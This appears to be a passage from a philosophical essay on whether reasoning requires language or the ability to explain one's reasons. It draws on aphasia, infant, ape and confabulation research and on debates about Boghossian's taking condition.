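A defender could also say that a thinker must once have been able to explain its reasoning. Davidson would need a similar change, since the men could no longer interpret ordinary sentences and premise (iv) would otherwise imply that they had no beliefs. Evidence from adults with aphasia cannot rule out this weaker requirement, because it shows that thought can continue without language but not that it can arise without it. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, pointed out that the men did not have brain damage from birth, so language may still be necessary for acquiring mathematics. Varley and colleagues also think that number words and grammar may help children learn it.

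### The brain's language areas

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, combine the aphasia studies with evidence from brain scans. A network of brain areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, responds when people understand or produce language, whether spoken, written or signed. These areas respond little when people do arithmetic, read computer code or think about what someone else believes. People with some genetic disorders, such as Williams syndrome, show the opposite pattern to aphasia, with an intellectual disability but nearly typical language. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that no form of thought tested so far requires language, but allow that future work may find one that does.

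Deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign may go years with little or no language. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, they can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, although some kinds of reasoning develop late. This is better evidence than aphasia against the view that a thinker must first have had language. It is not conclusive, because many of these children invent their own gestures, as Descartes noticed, and the gestures may serve some of the functions of a language.

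The strongest reply also concerns people who never acquired much language. *Brain function in language and associated networks*, a study of autistic children who speak little or not at all, argues that they come closest to showing what a human mind is like without language. It reports that some of them have a normal non-verbal IQ but that their understanding of meaning never reaches normal levels, even on non-verbal tests adapted for them. But autism affects much more than speech, so the lack of language may not be what limits these children's understanding. A child with limited understanding can also still think, and a normal non-verbal IQ score is some evidence of thought.

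In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull (2024) replies that language creates thoughts and that we use it mainly to communicate with ourselves. This is a theoretical conjecture, based partly on Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar. Someone who agrees with him has to explain how men with hardly any grammar could do the bracket problems. Varley and colleagues consider the possibility that language and mathematics share a mechanism for building structures, which aphasia disconnects from words but not from numbers. If so, something like grammar survived in these men, but this would not support the explanation criterion, because they still could not use it to explain anything in words.

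Arithmetic might be a special case because it has its own notation, so Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested logic in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*. In one task, people saw a list of numbers turn into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule. Seventeen healthy adults did this in a brain scanner. Their language areas were slightly more active when they worked out a rule than when they applied a known one, but this difference was less than a quarter of the difference between reading sentences and reading strings of made-up words.

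Another 23 scans involved written deductions, and some adults did both tasks. Each deduction began with a rule, for instance that a large block is never yellow. In an easy deduction, people learned that the block was large and had to infer that it was not yellow. In a harder one, they learned that the block was yellow and had to infer that it was not large. The language areas responded no more to the hard deductions than to the easy ones, which suggests that other areas deal with the extra difficulty. But the language areas responded strongly to both kinds, which Kean and colleagues attribute to reading the sentences. If those areas also contributed equally to both kinds of deduction, comparing them would not reveal it.

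The researchers also tested two men with severe aphasia, S.A. and G.S. S.A., who was 78, appears to be the man in the 2005 study. He found 19 of 25 number rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, and neither result differed reliably from those of 40 people without aphasia. Both men scored well above average for their age on a test of completing patterns of shapes. They did not attempt the written deductions because they could not have understood the sentences, so the evidence that they can still make deductions comes from the pattern test, which also involves guessing rules from examples.

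G.S. could sometimes draw the rule he had found, for instance that the numbers appear in reverse order. This fell short of the explanation criterion because he communicated only his conclusion, and not which other rules he had considered or why he had rejected them.

Some studies have found that people with worse aphasia also tend to reason worse. Kean and colleagues answer that a stroke often damages neighbouring brain areas, so one injury can cause both problems. This is a good reason to think that a few people with very poor language and good reasoning can be stronger evidence than a correlation across many patients. But two men are a small sample, as the researchers acknowledge. Like those in the earlier study, they had also learned to reason while their language was intact.

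### Infants who reason by elimination

Infants are a better test of whether reasoning can arise before language. Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants*, showed infants short films of two objects, such as an umbrella and a doll, whose tops looked the same. A screen hid both objects, and a cup scooped up one of them so that only its top was visible. Then the screen came down, revealing the umbrella. An adult would conclude that the doll was in the cup.

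In half of the films the cup contained the doll, and in the other half another umbrella. Infants tend to look longer at things they do not expect. The 24 infants aged 19 months looked at the impossible umbrella for 10.5 seconds on average and at the doll for 7.7. Another 24 infants, aged 12 months, looked at the umbrella for 7.6 seconds and at the doll for 6.2. The infants might simply have found it odd to see an umbrella twice, so the researchers made films in which seeing the same object twice was the logical outcome. Infants of both ages still looked longer at the illogical outcome.

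The researchers also measured what infants did when they could first work out what was in the cup. Their pupils widened more than when they already knew, and they shifted their gaze from the visible object to the cup in 71 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent. Adults watching similar films showed a similar pattern. This makes it more likely that the infants drew a conclusion at that moment rather than just reacting to a strange ending.

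Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues acknowledge that the infants might have reached this conclusion through a system for keeping track of objects, without anything like the concepts "or" and "not". If that system works automatically, as early vision does, its conclusions may not come from the infant's own person-level reasoning. Looking times and pupil measurements cannot settle this. The infants also had some language, since most children understand some words by 12 months. But they could not have explained why the doll had to be in the cup, so anyone who accepts that they worked it out has to reject the explanation criterion in its plain form.

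### Apes and cups

Apes never acquire language in the wild, so a defender of the view that thought requires language cannot appeal to language the apes once had. In an experiment that Josep Call published in 2004, and that Melis discusses, an ape sees two empty cups. The experimenter hides food in one of them behind a screen, so the ape cannot tell which, then removes the screen and shows that one cup is empty. Many apes immediately choose the other. When Engelmann and colleagues repeated the test with 16 chimpanzees in 2023, the animals chose correctly in 95 per cent of trials.

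The simplest rival explanation is that apes avoid any cup they have seen to be empty, without drawing a conclusion about the other one. Melis reports that this has lost support, because animals also succeed in versions where they never see an empty cup. Susan Carey and her colleagues have a more plausible explanation. An ape might treat the cups as two places to search and, once one is ruled out, try the other without being certain that the food is there. Or it might guess one cup and switch if that cup is empty. Neither strategy requires the ape to understand that the food must be in one cup or the other.

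Engelmann and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with three cups. They hid one piece of food in a cup that stood alone and another in one of a pair of cups, then let the chimpanzee choose one cup. The chimpanzees chose the lone cup, which always contained food, only 51 per cent of the time. The researchers took this as a reason to doubt that chimpanzees use logic even with two cups. Melis disagrees, because nothing in the three-cup task lets the animal eliminate a cup. It has to compare a certainty with a fifty-fifty chance, and apes find such comparisons hard. He is right that failing this task does not show that chimpanzees cannot reason by elimination, just as people who fail a university logic exam can still make simple deductions. But an ape that guesses and then changes its mind would do equally well with two cups, so success in that task is not proof of reasoning by elimination.

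Whether the apes use logic matters less for the explanation criterion. Even an ape that only revises a guess forms a new expectation because of what it has just seen, which is a modest case of reaching a conclusion for a reason. Davidson would deny that the ape has any beliefs to revise, and no result with cups could change his mind, because his argument depends on premise (ii), that having beliefs requires the concept of belief, and not on how well an animal solves problems. But revising a guess does not seem to require that concept. If premise (ii) is false, the ape's inability to talk is no reason to deny that it worked out where the food was.

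## Whether drawing an inference requires knowing why

An ape that finds one cup empty and reaches for the other may have drawn a conclusion, or the sight of the empty cup may simply have caused it to try the other one. One way to tell the difference is to apply premise (2) of the four-line argument, that a system reaches conclusions for reasons only if it can state those reasons in order. Philosophers who study inference have considered a weaker requirement, that the thinker must in some way appreciate that the conclusion follows. If even that requirement is too strong, (2) is very hard to defend.

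Paul Boghossian, a philosopher at New York University, has developed the best-known version of this requirement. His paper *What is inference?* (2012) opens with this example. You wake up and remember that it rained last night. You know that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, so you conclude that they are wet and choose your shoes accordingly. This inference takes almost no effort, but it is conscious, and it is something you do yourself.

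Boghossian (2016), in *Reasoning and Reflection*, holds that anyone who makes an inference must take their premises to support their conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because they take the premises to support it. He adapts this "taking condition" from a remark by the logician Gottlob Frege. People can meet the condition even if they are wrong about what supports what. Someone who concludes from her horoscope that she will pass an exam has still made an inference, provided she took the horoscope to be evidence.

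The condition goes with Boghossian's description of person-level reasoning as a mental action. On his account, the person performing it is aware of why they are moving from some beliefs to others, or can become aware of it. Susanna Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, calls this the self-awareness condition. An adult who is aware of why they believe something can usually say why, so this condition comes close to premise (2), but it requires less. If someone asks why you think the streets are wet, "Because it rained" is a good enough answer, and you don't have to know which principle of logic makes the step a good one.

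### What the condition is meant to explain

Boghossian describes a habitually depressed man who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think "But there is so much suffering in the world". The first thought causes the second because of what it is about, yet the man has not inferred the second from the first. Boghossian's explanation is that the man does not take his own enjoyment to support the claim about suffering; one thought merely reminds him of the other. His having fun is no evidence of suffering, but that does not explain why he has made no inference, since a bad inference is still an inference.

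We also hold people answerable for how they reason. If a juror decides that a defendant is guilty because of his accent, we blame her for it, but we do not blame her for poor digestion, which she does not control. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, concludes that inferring must be something a person does and could have done differently. He thinks that such an action needs an aim and a view about how to achieve it. In inference, the aim is to work out what one has reason to believe, and taking the premises to support the conclusion provides the view.

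The condition might also explain why we can't make some valid inferences. Boghossian assumes that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but he says that no normal adult could infer it from them in a single step. We can imagine a creature whose brain is wired to go straight from the axioms to the theorem. He argues that we can't make that inference because none of us can see in one step that the axioms support the theorem. McHugh and Way (2016) reply in *Against the Taking Condition* that we would then need to know why nobody can see this in one step, and that the reason may directly explain why nobody can make the inference.

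The philosopher Hilary Kornblith thinks that reasoning needs no such reflection, and gives the piping plover as an example. When a predator comes near its nest, the plover pretends to have a broken wing and lures the predator away. If a person walks past every day and does no harm, the plover stops pretending for that person, but starts again when a stranger takes the same path. Boghossian replies that the plover may only be following a slightly more complicated built-in rule, to perform the display unless the intruder has proved harmless. An alarm system also responds to information, and it does not reason. He is right that flexible behaviour alone does not prove that an animal reasons. However, to follow this rule the plover must learn which intruders are harmless, and one could write a similar rule for a postman who learns which dogs bite.

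Boghossian excludes the plover mainly because it could not have done otherwise, and so cannot be responsible for what it concludes. He excludes machines because we do not hold them responsible for their reasoning, though we might blame their designers, builders or users. These reasons give little help to anyone relying on premise (3), that a particular system cannot state its reasons. If Boghossian is right, a machine that explained every step perfectly would still not be inferring anything if nobody could hold it responsible.

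### Carroll's regress

The taking condition faces an old difficulty, Lewis Carroll's regress, which he presented as a conversation between Achilles and a tortoise. The rain example is enough to show how it works:

(A) It rained last night.

(B) If it rained last night, the streets are wet.

(Z) The streets are wet.

Suppose you believe A and B. According to the taking condition, you infer Z only if you also take A and B to support Z. The natural way to understand this is that you have a further belief:

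(C) If A and B are true, Z is true.

C has to help you reach Z, because the condition says that you draw the conclusion because of it. If it helps by being another premise, you are now inferring Z from A, B and C. The taking condition applies to this inference as well, so you must take these three premises to support Z:

(D) If A, B and C are true, Z is true.

If D is a premise too, you need yet another belief, about A, B, C and D. The list of premises never ends, so you never conclude that the streets are wet. But people do reach such conclusions, so taking cannot be a belief that serves as a premise.

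Boghossian accepts this and suggests that taking A and B to support Z is a background condition. It must be in place for A and B to count as your reasons for Z, but it is not itself one of those reasons. This keeps Carroll's list of premises from growing, but it does not yet explain how you come to take A and B to support Z, or how doing so leads you to Z.

In *Comment on Paul Boghossian*, Crispin Wright (2013) argues that these questions bring the regress back. You might take a general principle to be true, for instance that whenever one thing is true and implies another, the other is true as well. You then have to recognise that rain and wet streets are an instance of the principle, which looks like an inference. Or you might take something to be true only about rain and wet streets. But you can make any number of new inferences of the same form, and you cannot have a separate state stored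 in advance for each. You would have to derive what you take to be true in each case from something more general, which again looks like an inference.

Boghossian answers each half of the problem. He says we come to take premises to support a conclusion through intuition, a vivid impression that whenever premises like these are true, the conclusion must be true too. An intuition does not need an earlier inference to justify it. To show how a general state can guide a particular step, he gives the example of a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. This intention controls what the player does, and Boghossian says the player can act on it without inferring anything.

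Declan Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, thinks that the tennis player does infer, but too fast to do it consciously. The player intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left, believes that it is coming to his left, and so hits a backhand. Boghossian could insist that this is not an inference because the player does not take anything to support anything, but he would then be assuming the taking condition in order to defend it.

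Wright argues more generally that if thinking is possible at all, some steps in it must be ones a thinker can properly make without first taking them to be in order. He sees no good reason to deny that ordinary inferences can be among these steps. This is the most serious objection to the taking condition, because it does not depend on any view about the minds of animals or children. Boghossian's best remaining defence is that we hold people responsible for their inferences and need the condition to explain why.

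### Quick inferences and children's inferences

Boghossian admits that most inferences do not feel as if they involve taking the premises to support the conclusion. In what he calls fully explicit reasoning, you ask yourself what else you have reason to believe and then judge that your premises support a certain conclusion. When you conclude that the streets are wet, you don't ask yourself this, and the conclusion seems to come by itself. He answers that you still aim to find out what else you have reason to believe, and still take your premises to support the conclusion, but that both are tacit and guide you without being conscious. Similarly, people learn to unlock a phone by following instructions, and later they do it while thinking about something else. They still have the instructions, since they try to recall them when the phone fails to respond.

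As evidence, he points out that "so" is always appropriate before a conclusion, even when the inference was quick. The word seems to show that the speaker takes the conclusion to have support. McHugh and Way reply that the word may show only that the speaker is making an inference.

Children are a harder case, because they may not be able to think that one claim supports another. In Boghossian's example, a boy, Jack, is playing hide and seek with Jill and sees her bicycle propped against a tree. He reasons that she would not have left it there if she were hiding behind that tree, so she must be behind another one. Boghossian counts this as an inference. He conjectures that children acquire a general idea of one thing following from another when they learn to distinguish appearance from reality, at about three or four, although he says he does not know the research. He also notes that we tell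 children not to jump to conclusions, which suggests that we hold them responsible for their reasoning.

He is also reluctant to rely much on claims about the minds of children and animals, because we understand those minds poorly. His caution is sensible, but the infants who saw the films of the umbrella and the doll were only 12 and 19 months old. If they worked out what was in the cup, either children can take one thing to support another much earlier than he supposes, or they can infer without doing so.

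Smithies finds a conflict between Boghossian's answers. Boghossian stops the regress by treating taking as an intuition, which is a conscious impression, but he accounts for quick inferences by treating it as tacit, and therefore not conscious. He might reply that the intuition comes first and later becomes tacit, as the phone instructions do. But he would then have to withdraw his 2016 claim that the rules guiding our reasoning have probably always been tacit.

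Even if the taking condition survives these objections, it only partly supports premise (2). It implies that a system that could never become aware of why it reached a conclusion would not be inferring, but it does not mention language. The men with severe aphasia who solved problems with brackets could have taken each step of a calculation to support the next, although they had lost the grammar needed to say so.

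### The clerk at the post office

Siegel argues that even articulate adults often infer without being able to say what they are responding to. Suppose you are queuing at a post office while the clerk chats with the customer in front of you about postage and stamps, and it strikes you that the clerk is kind. You are responding to a combination of what she says, her friendly and forthright manner, her facial expressions, her tone of voice and the way she handles the packages. But you could not say what made you think she was kind, or name any general rule that connects such signs with kindness.

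Siegel counts this as an inference because your conclusion is only as good as what it is based on. The clerk may handle packages carefully out of habit, without thinking about what they mean to their senders. If so, her care is a poor reason to think she is kind, and your belief is worse for depending on it. We expect inferred conclusions to depend on their grounds in this way. Yet you do not know what your conclusion depends on, and you could not find out by reflecting. If Siegel's case is possible and she has described it correctly, the self-awareness condition is false.

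A defender of the taking condition could say that you do take it that *something* about the clerk shows that she is kind. Siegel replies that this vague thought does not explain why you reached your conclusion, whereas the clerk's tone and manner do. The defender could instead say that you take her tone and manner to support the conclusion but cannot tell that you do. Siegel doubts that this hidden state would add anything to your response to them, and it would not help you explain your reasoning.

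According to Smithies, Boghossian has said of such cases that when a claim suddenly strikes you as true, you have an intuition, which your earlier experience causes without providing premises for it. Smithies replies with his own example, in which you go to bed wondering whether a friend will cancel tomorrow's bike ride because of the weather forecast, and you wake up knowing that they will. If your beliefs about the forecast and your friend had been lucky guesses, you would not *know* this, so those beliefs did more than cause your conclusion. This is a good reply for the bike ride, where it is clear which beliefs are involved. It is less clear that you have any beliefs about the clerk's tone of voice, and a critic could say that you simply perceive her as kind. Siegel stipulates that this is not what happens.

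Siegel holds that inferring is a distinctive way of responding to information, and that it doesn't require any thought about what supports what. She distinguishes it from other ways one thought can lead to another, such as rhyme or the link between "salt" and "pepper". The main objection is that a mind which doesn't appreciate that its premises support its conclusion is merely caused to move from one state to another. Siegel replies that the response can itself be the appreciation. A joke can deserve your laughter even if you can never say what is funny about it. This is plausible for jokes, and perhaps for the clerk. But Siegel doesn't analyze what makes a response inferential, so her account gives little help in deciding whether an unfamiliar system is making inferences or merely being caused to move from state to state.

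If Siegel is right, premise (2) is false of ordinary adults whenever they draw a conclusion like the one about the clerk. One could weaken (2) to require only that a thinker be able to explain some of its conclusions. You would meet that requirement, since you could easily explain why you think the streets are wet. But a system's failure to explain a particular answer would then not show that it didn't reach that answer by thinking.

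### Inference without taking

Smithies thinks that creatures with almost no words can infer too. A toddler hears the front door open and says "Dada!" She seems to know that her father is home without having seen him, and Smithies can't think how she could know this except by inference. Yet she has no concept of evidence or support. A dog that fetches a ball to play with the person at the door may be similar.

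The toddler may only associate the sound of the door with her father. The taking condition was supposed to separate inference from association, but Smithies argues that it does not. Imagine that the depressed man takes his having fun to show that the world is full of suffering, and that this causes him, by association, to believe that he is the King of Spain. He has not inferred that he is a king. But the same beliefs might also cause him, by association, to believe that the world is full of suffering. He would then believe this conclusion because he took his premise to support it, yet he would not have inferred it. Inference depends on how the premises produce the conclusion, which the taking condition does not specify.

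This is a good argument against the condition, but it doesn't give Smithies a test of his own. He doubts that anyone can explain inference in more basic terms, so we cannot use his theory to determine whether the toddler is inferring. We might find out by watching her. If she says "Dada!" when the door opens even though her father is already sitting next to her, association is the more likely explanation. If she looks puzzled, or says "Mama!", that is some evidence that she is working out who is there.

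Smithies also replies to the argument from responsibility. We hold people responsible for beliefs they do not infer. We would criticise someone who looked at a blue sky and, for no good reason, refused to believe it was blue. Yet a person can believe that the sky is blue because it looks blue without taking its appearance to be evidence. If we can be responsible for perceptual beliefs without taking anything to be evidence for them, it is hard to see why responsibility for inferences should require such taking. Boghossian responds that the content of a perceptual belief is already present in the experience, while an inference goes beyond its premises. That difference is real, but it does not show that taking is needed for inference and not for perception.

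McHugh and Way also drop the taking condition, but they keep the weaker claim that drawing a conclusion *commits* you to the claim that your premises support it. Suppose you think your keys are either in your bag or in your jacket, find that they are not in your jacket, and conclude that they are in your bag. You are committed in the sense that it would be irrational to draw this conclusion while also judging that your premises do not support it. But you can have a commitment without ever having thought about it, just as your beliefs commit you to many consequences you have never considered. A system that cannot explain itself can therefore infer, and others can criticise its inferences even if it could not understand the criticism. The obvious complaint is that McHugh and Way don't say in this paper what inference is. They only list several things that might distinguish it from one belief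 merely causing another, including having an aim and following a rule.

Wright proposes that you infer a conclusion when your reason for accepting it is simply that you accept the premises. He compares this with action. Someone who wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge can go to the kitchen for those reasons without thinking of them *as* reasons. He adds that a child or a clever dog can act for reasons without having the concept of a reason.

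Wright admits that he has difficulty accounting for bad reasoning. Many people tend to argue like this: if it rained, the streets are wet; it didn't rain; so the streets are not wet. This is a fallacy, since a burst pipe could have wet them. Wright thinks that sound patterns of inference are partly what makes our states beliefs at all, because if a creature never reasoned soundly, we would have no grounds for saying that it believed one thing rather than another. He cannot say the same about unsound patterns, so he has no account of what makes the fallacy an inference. He also does not analyze what it is to believe or do something for a reason, a notion premise (1) relies on.

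### Rules built into the mind

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum want an account that psychologists can test. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, say that a transition from one mental state to another is an inference if and only if it meets three conditions:

(i) Both states are built from parts in the way that a sentence is built from words.

(ii) A rule built into the mind's architecture applies to the first state and yields the second because of how each state's parts fit together.

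(iii) No other factor intervenes to produce the second state.

Suppose you think that Bertha is a brown cow. If your mind has a built-in rule that drops the adjective from thoughts such as "X is a brown cow" and "X is a small dog", you will then think that Bertha is a cow. The rule is built in if your mind would make this step whenever you had a thought of that form, unless something such as an injury or a memory limit interfered. You do not have to believe the rule or be able to state it. Because the rule is not a belief, it cannot become a premise, so Carroll's regress does not start.

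Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues. People saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds. Then p appeared for a twentieth of a second, between other images that kept people from noticing it. This made q easier for them to process, but flashing q instead did not make p easier to process. An association between p and q should work in both directions, so the result suggests that people were making the valid inference from p to q without knowing it. However, most people could easily explain such a simple inference if they saw both premises clearly, so the experiment does not show that anyone can infer without the *ability* to explain.

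The two philosophers also distinguish inference from association by how each can be changed. Suppose you discover that bananas are really red and that an elaborate prank had fooled you. You will stop inferring that something is yellow from the fact that it is a banana. But if you merely associate two thoughts, no argument will break the link, which weakens only if you repeatedly encounter one without the other.

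Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat taking premises to support a conclusion as an optional addition to inference. They imagine a logician whose theory implies that the step from "p" and "if p then q" to "q" is invalid. Her mind makes the step anyway, because the rule is built in, but she would not endorse it, although most people would. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that she infers just as other people do, but that only those who would endorse the step take the premises to support the conclusion in the full sense.

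A system that cannot explain itself can therefore infer, provided that its states have the right structure and the right rules connect them. Finding out whether they do requires experiments on how the system works, and asking the system cannot replace them. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account excludes much of what people ordinarily call inference. For example, they count Brandom's step from "red" to "coloured" as only an association unless the thinker also has the thought that red things are coloured. Your conclusion about the clerk probably fails their conditions too.

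A more serious problem is that the three conditions leave open whether the thinker or only some part of it follows the rules, while the four-line argument is about the thinker. A very simple program can apply rules of logic to strings of symbols. It seems to meet all three conditions unless its strings are not mental states, and the conditions include no criterion for what would make a string a mental state.

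### Similarity and the feeling that something follows

Lions that attack giraffes in sandy riverbeds seem to have a reason for doing so, even though their thoughts may not be built like sentences. Cameron Buckner, who uses this example, suggests that such practical inferences rest on judgements of similarity. A giraffe floundering in sand looks more like prey the lion can bring down than like an animal that could kick it to death. On this view, the lion infers that it can attack because it sees the resemblance. It needs neither words nor a logical rule to do this, so an animal that cannot explain anything can still draw inferences.

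The best objection is that responding to similarity can be a mere habit. A pigeon that has learned to peck at a green light will also peck at a bluish-green one, and few people would say that it has drawn a conclusion. Buckner answers that some animals have some control over these judgements, because they are sensitive to how good the match is. A lion that hesitated when the sand looked firm would fit his description better than one that charged at every giraffe near a river. But we cannot tell what lions are comparing by watching them hunt, so the example illustrates his theory without doing much to confirm it.

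Nicholas Shea, in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, proposes that people have a similar sensitivity to their own inferences. He borrows the philosopher Michael Dummett's case of someone reading a mathematical proof who understands every line but at one point cannot see why the next line follows. Even if teachers had drilled her to write down that line, she would have no sense that it followed. Shea suggests that she lacks a *feeling of reliability*. Psychologists have found that people have such feelings about what they perceive and remember, and that feeling uncertain makes them more likely to stop and check. There is good evidence of similar signals in some animals and in infants, who lack concepts such as truth and evidence.

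Shea thinks a feeling fits the facts better than Boghossian's tacit belief. A tacit belief is not conscious, so it cannot explain why a step that makes sense to us feels different from one that doesn't. He also doubts that ordinary people have this belief. Many people, if asked why they accept a conclusion they drew using "if" or "and", could not give the justification Boghossian expects unless they had taken philosophy classes.

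Shea remains neutral on whether every inference requires a feeling that the step is reliable. Either way, a thinker need not be able to explain the inference, because one can feel that a step is reliable without knowing why. Shea accepts that an invalid step can also feel as if it follows. He presents the claim that such feelings accompany inferences as plausible rather than proven.

After years of the same habit, the depressed man might begin to feel as if the suffering in the world followed from his having fun, but it is doubtful that this feeling alone would turn his association into an inference. Shea agrees that the feeling is not enough to make a causal transition something the thinker does. So he, like Siegel and Smithies, does not fully explain the difference between inferring a belief and merely being caused to have it.

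## How well people's explanations match their own reasoning

Premise (2) of the four-line argument requires thinkers to be able to state their reasons. If stating reasons means giving a process report, psychologists can test how well people do it. They change something about a situation, measure whether the change affects what people choose or conclude, and then ask those people what influenced them.

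### Stockings, cords and detergents

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, gathered the best-known evidence that people explain their own reasoning badly. In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer asked whether position might have affected their choice.

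An older experiment they discuss is closer to reasoning. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion as he walked by, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they had found it, they said things like "It just dawned on me". Fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had shown to be useless. All of them said that the twirling had helped and that the moving cord had not.

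These people were certainly thinking, and they could have justified their solution by pointing out that a swinging cord comes within reach. But most of them could not say what had led them to it, so they are counterexamples to premise (2) if it requires thinkers to report fully how they reached a solution.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named the first member of a category that came to mind, such as a detergent. Across eight tests, memorising a related pair raised the frequency of the expected answer (in this case, the brand Tide) from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. This is weaker evidence about reasoning, because naming the first detergent you think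 of is association rather than reasoning.

Nisbett and Wilson think that when someone asks us why we did something, we usually work out a plausible cause. The weave of a stocking is a plausible reason for preferring it, unlike its place on a table. Their theory allows for many correct answers, such as your explanation of why you dislike a stranger who hit you and walked off. They expect people to miss less obvious influences, such as another person's posture or tone of voice, which Siegel's customer at the post office could not identify.

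### Guesses by people who were not there

If explanations come from common beliefs about what is plausible, an outsider should be able to produce the same ones. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read the file of someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five factors between readers. The file might mention that the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic results, had spilled coffee during her interview or had been in a serious car accident, and the reader might expect to meet her. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each factor had affected each rating. Comparing the ratings of different groups of readers showed the factors' true effects. Observers who had read no file answered general questions, such as how much knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her.

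The table gives the results as correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were very accurate about what had affected their judgements of intelligence, but the observers did just as well, at 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

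That is a sensible test for introspection, but a person who fails it was not necessarily guessing. A stranger might also say that you are sweating because the room is hot, yet you may still know it at first hand. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, make a related objection, that the comparison with observers confounds any test of the hypothesis. They also argue that the 1977 review was selective, and that participants may have said what they thought the experimenters expected to hear.

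Another weakness of the correlations is that each one compares averages for only five factors. Since each woman read only one file, nobody could measure how the spilled coffee had affected her own judgement. A later reanalysis of the data concluded that the readers did have some access to their own mental processes.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several limits. They mostly chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results do not measure how often people are wrong in daily life. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Position may also have been only one of several causes, in which case a shopper who mentioned something else could have been partly right.

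*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a more basic objection to the way people read the stocking experiment, arguing that introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding, while the position of the stockings is a cause of that process. Suppose a shopper works along the row, the last pair seems softest to her, and she chooses it for that reason. "It felt softest" is then a true statement of her reason, even though the pair's position made it feel softest. Premise (2) asks for a thinker's reasons, so a defender can say that the shopper need not mention position, because it was never one of hers. But the experiment did not record what went through shoppers' minds as they chose, so we can't tell how many of them chose this way.

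### Explaining a choice one did not make

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Hall, Johansson and colleagues observed that the 1977 paper was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, but that no experimental programme was continuing its work. They had already devised one, based on a card trick.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons. On three of these trials, he secretly handed them the photograph they had not chosen.

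People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Including swaps they later said they had noticed raises the figure to at most 26 per cent. People with unlimited time to look noticed more swaps than those with only two or five seconds, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

When people missed a swap, they usually explained a choice they had not made. Some gave a reason that could not have been theirs, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. A few gave reasons that fitted only the original face, such as her smile, when the woman in the photograph now looked solemn. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. According to The Psychologist, Johansson said that interviews afterwards confirmed that the effect was real and that people were not just afraid to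 mention the swap. The same group later switched jams and teas after people had chosen between them, and people noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

The explanation about dark hair is a clear case of confabulation, a sincere explanation that does not match the cause. But the experimenter had misled these people about which face they had chosen. Someone who forgets which photograph she pointed to will naturally look for reasons in the one she is holding, so her mistake is partly one of memory. The experiment shows that a false explanation can sound just like a true one. It leaves open how often people's explanations are false when nobody has tricked them. Johansson and colleagues mention the radical possibility that confabulation is the norm, without claiming to have established it.

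How people reach their explanations also matters. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment in 2013, but after some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall, step by step, what had happened while they were choosing. With this help, participants detected about 80 per cent of the swaps. *People confabulate with high confidence* adds that people confabulate confidently when their decision had only weak support in their minds. Both findings suggest that people perform worst when they choose hurriedly between two faces.

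### Split brains

Some people with severe epilepsy have had an operation that cuts the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. If such a person looks straight ahead, a picture flashed on the left reaches only the right hemisphere, and one flashed on the right reaches only the left. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand, and usually only the left can speak.

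Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described a patient, P.S., in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, and asked him to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. The shovel went with the snow, but his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow. When they asked him to explain, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. In another test, Gazzaniga flashed the word "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere. The patient stood up and, when Gazzaniga asked why, said he was going to get a Coke.

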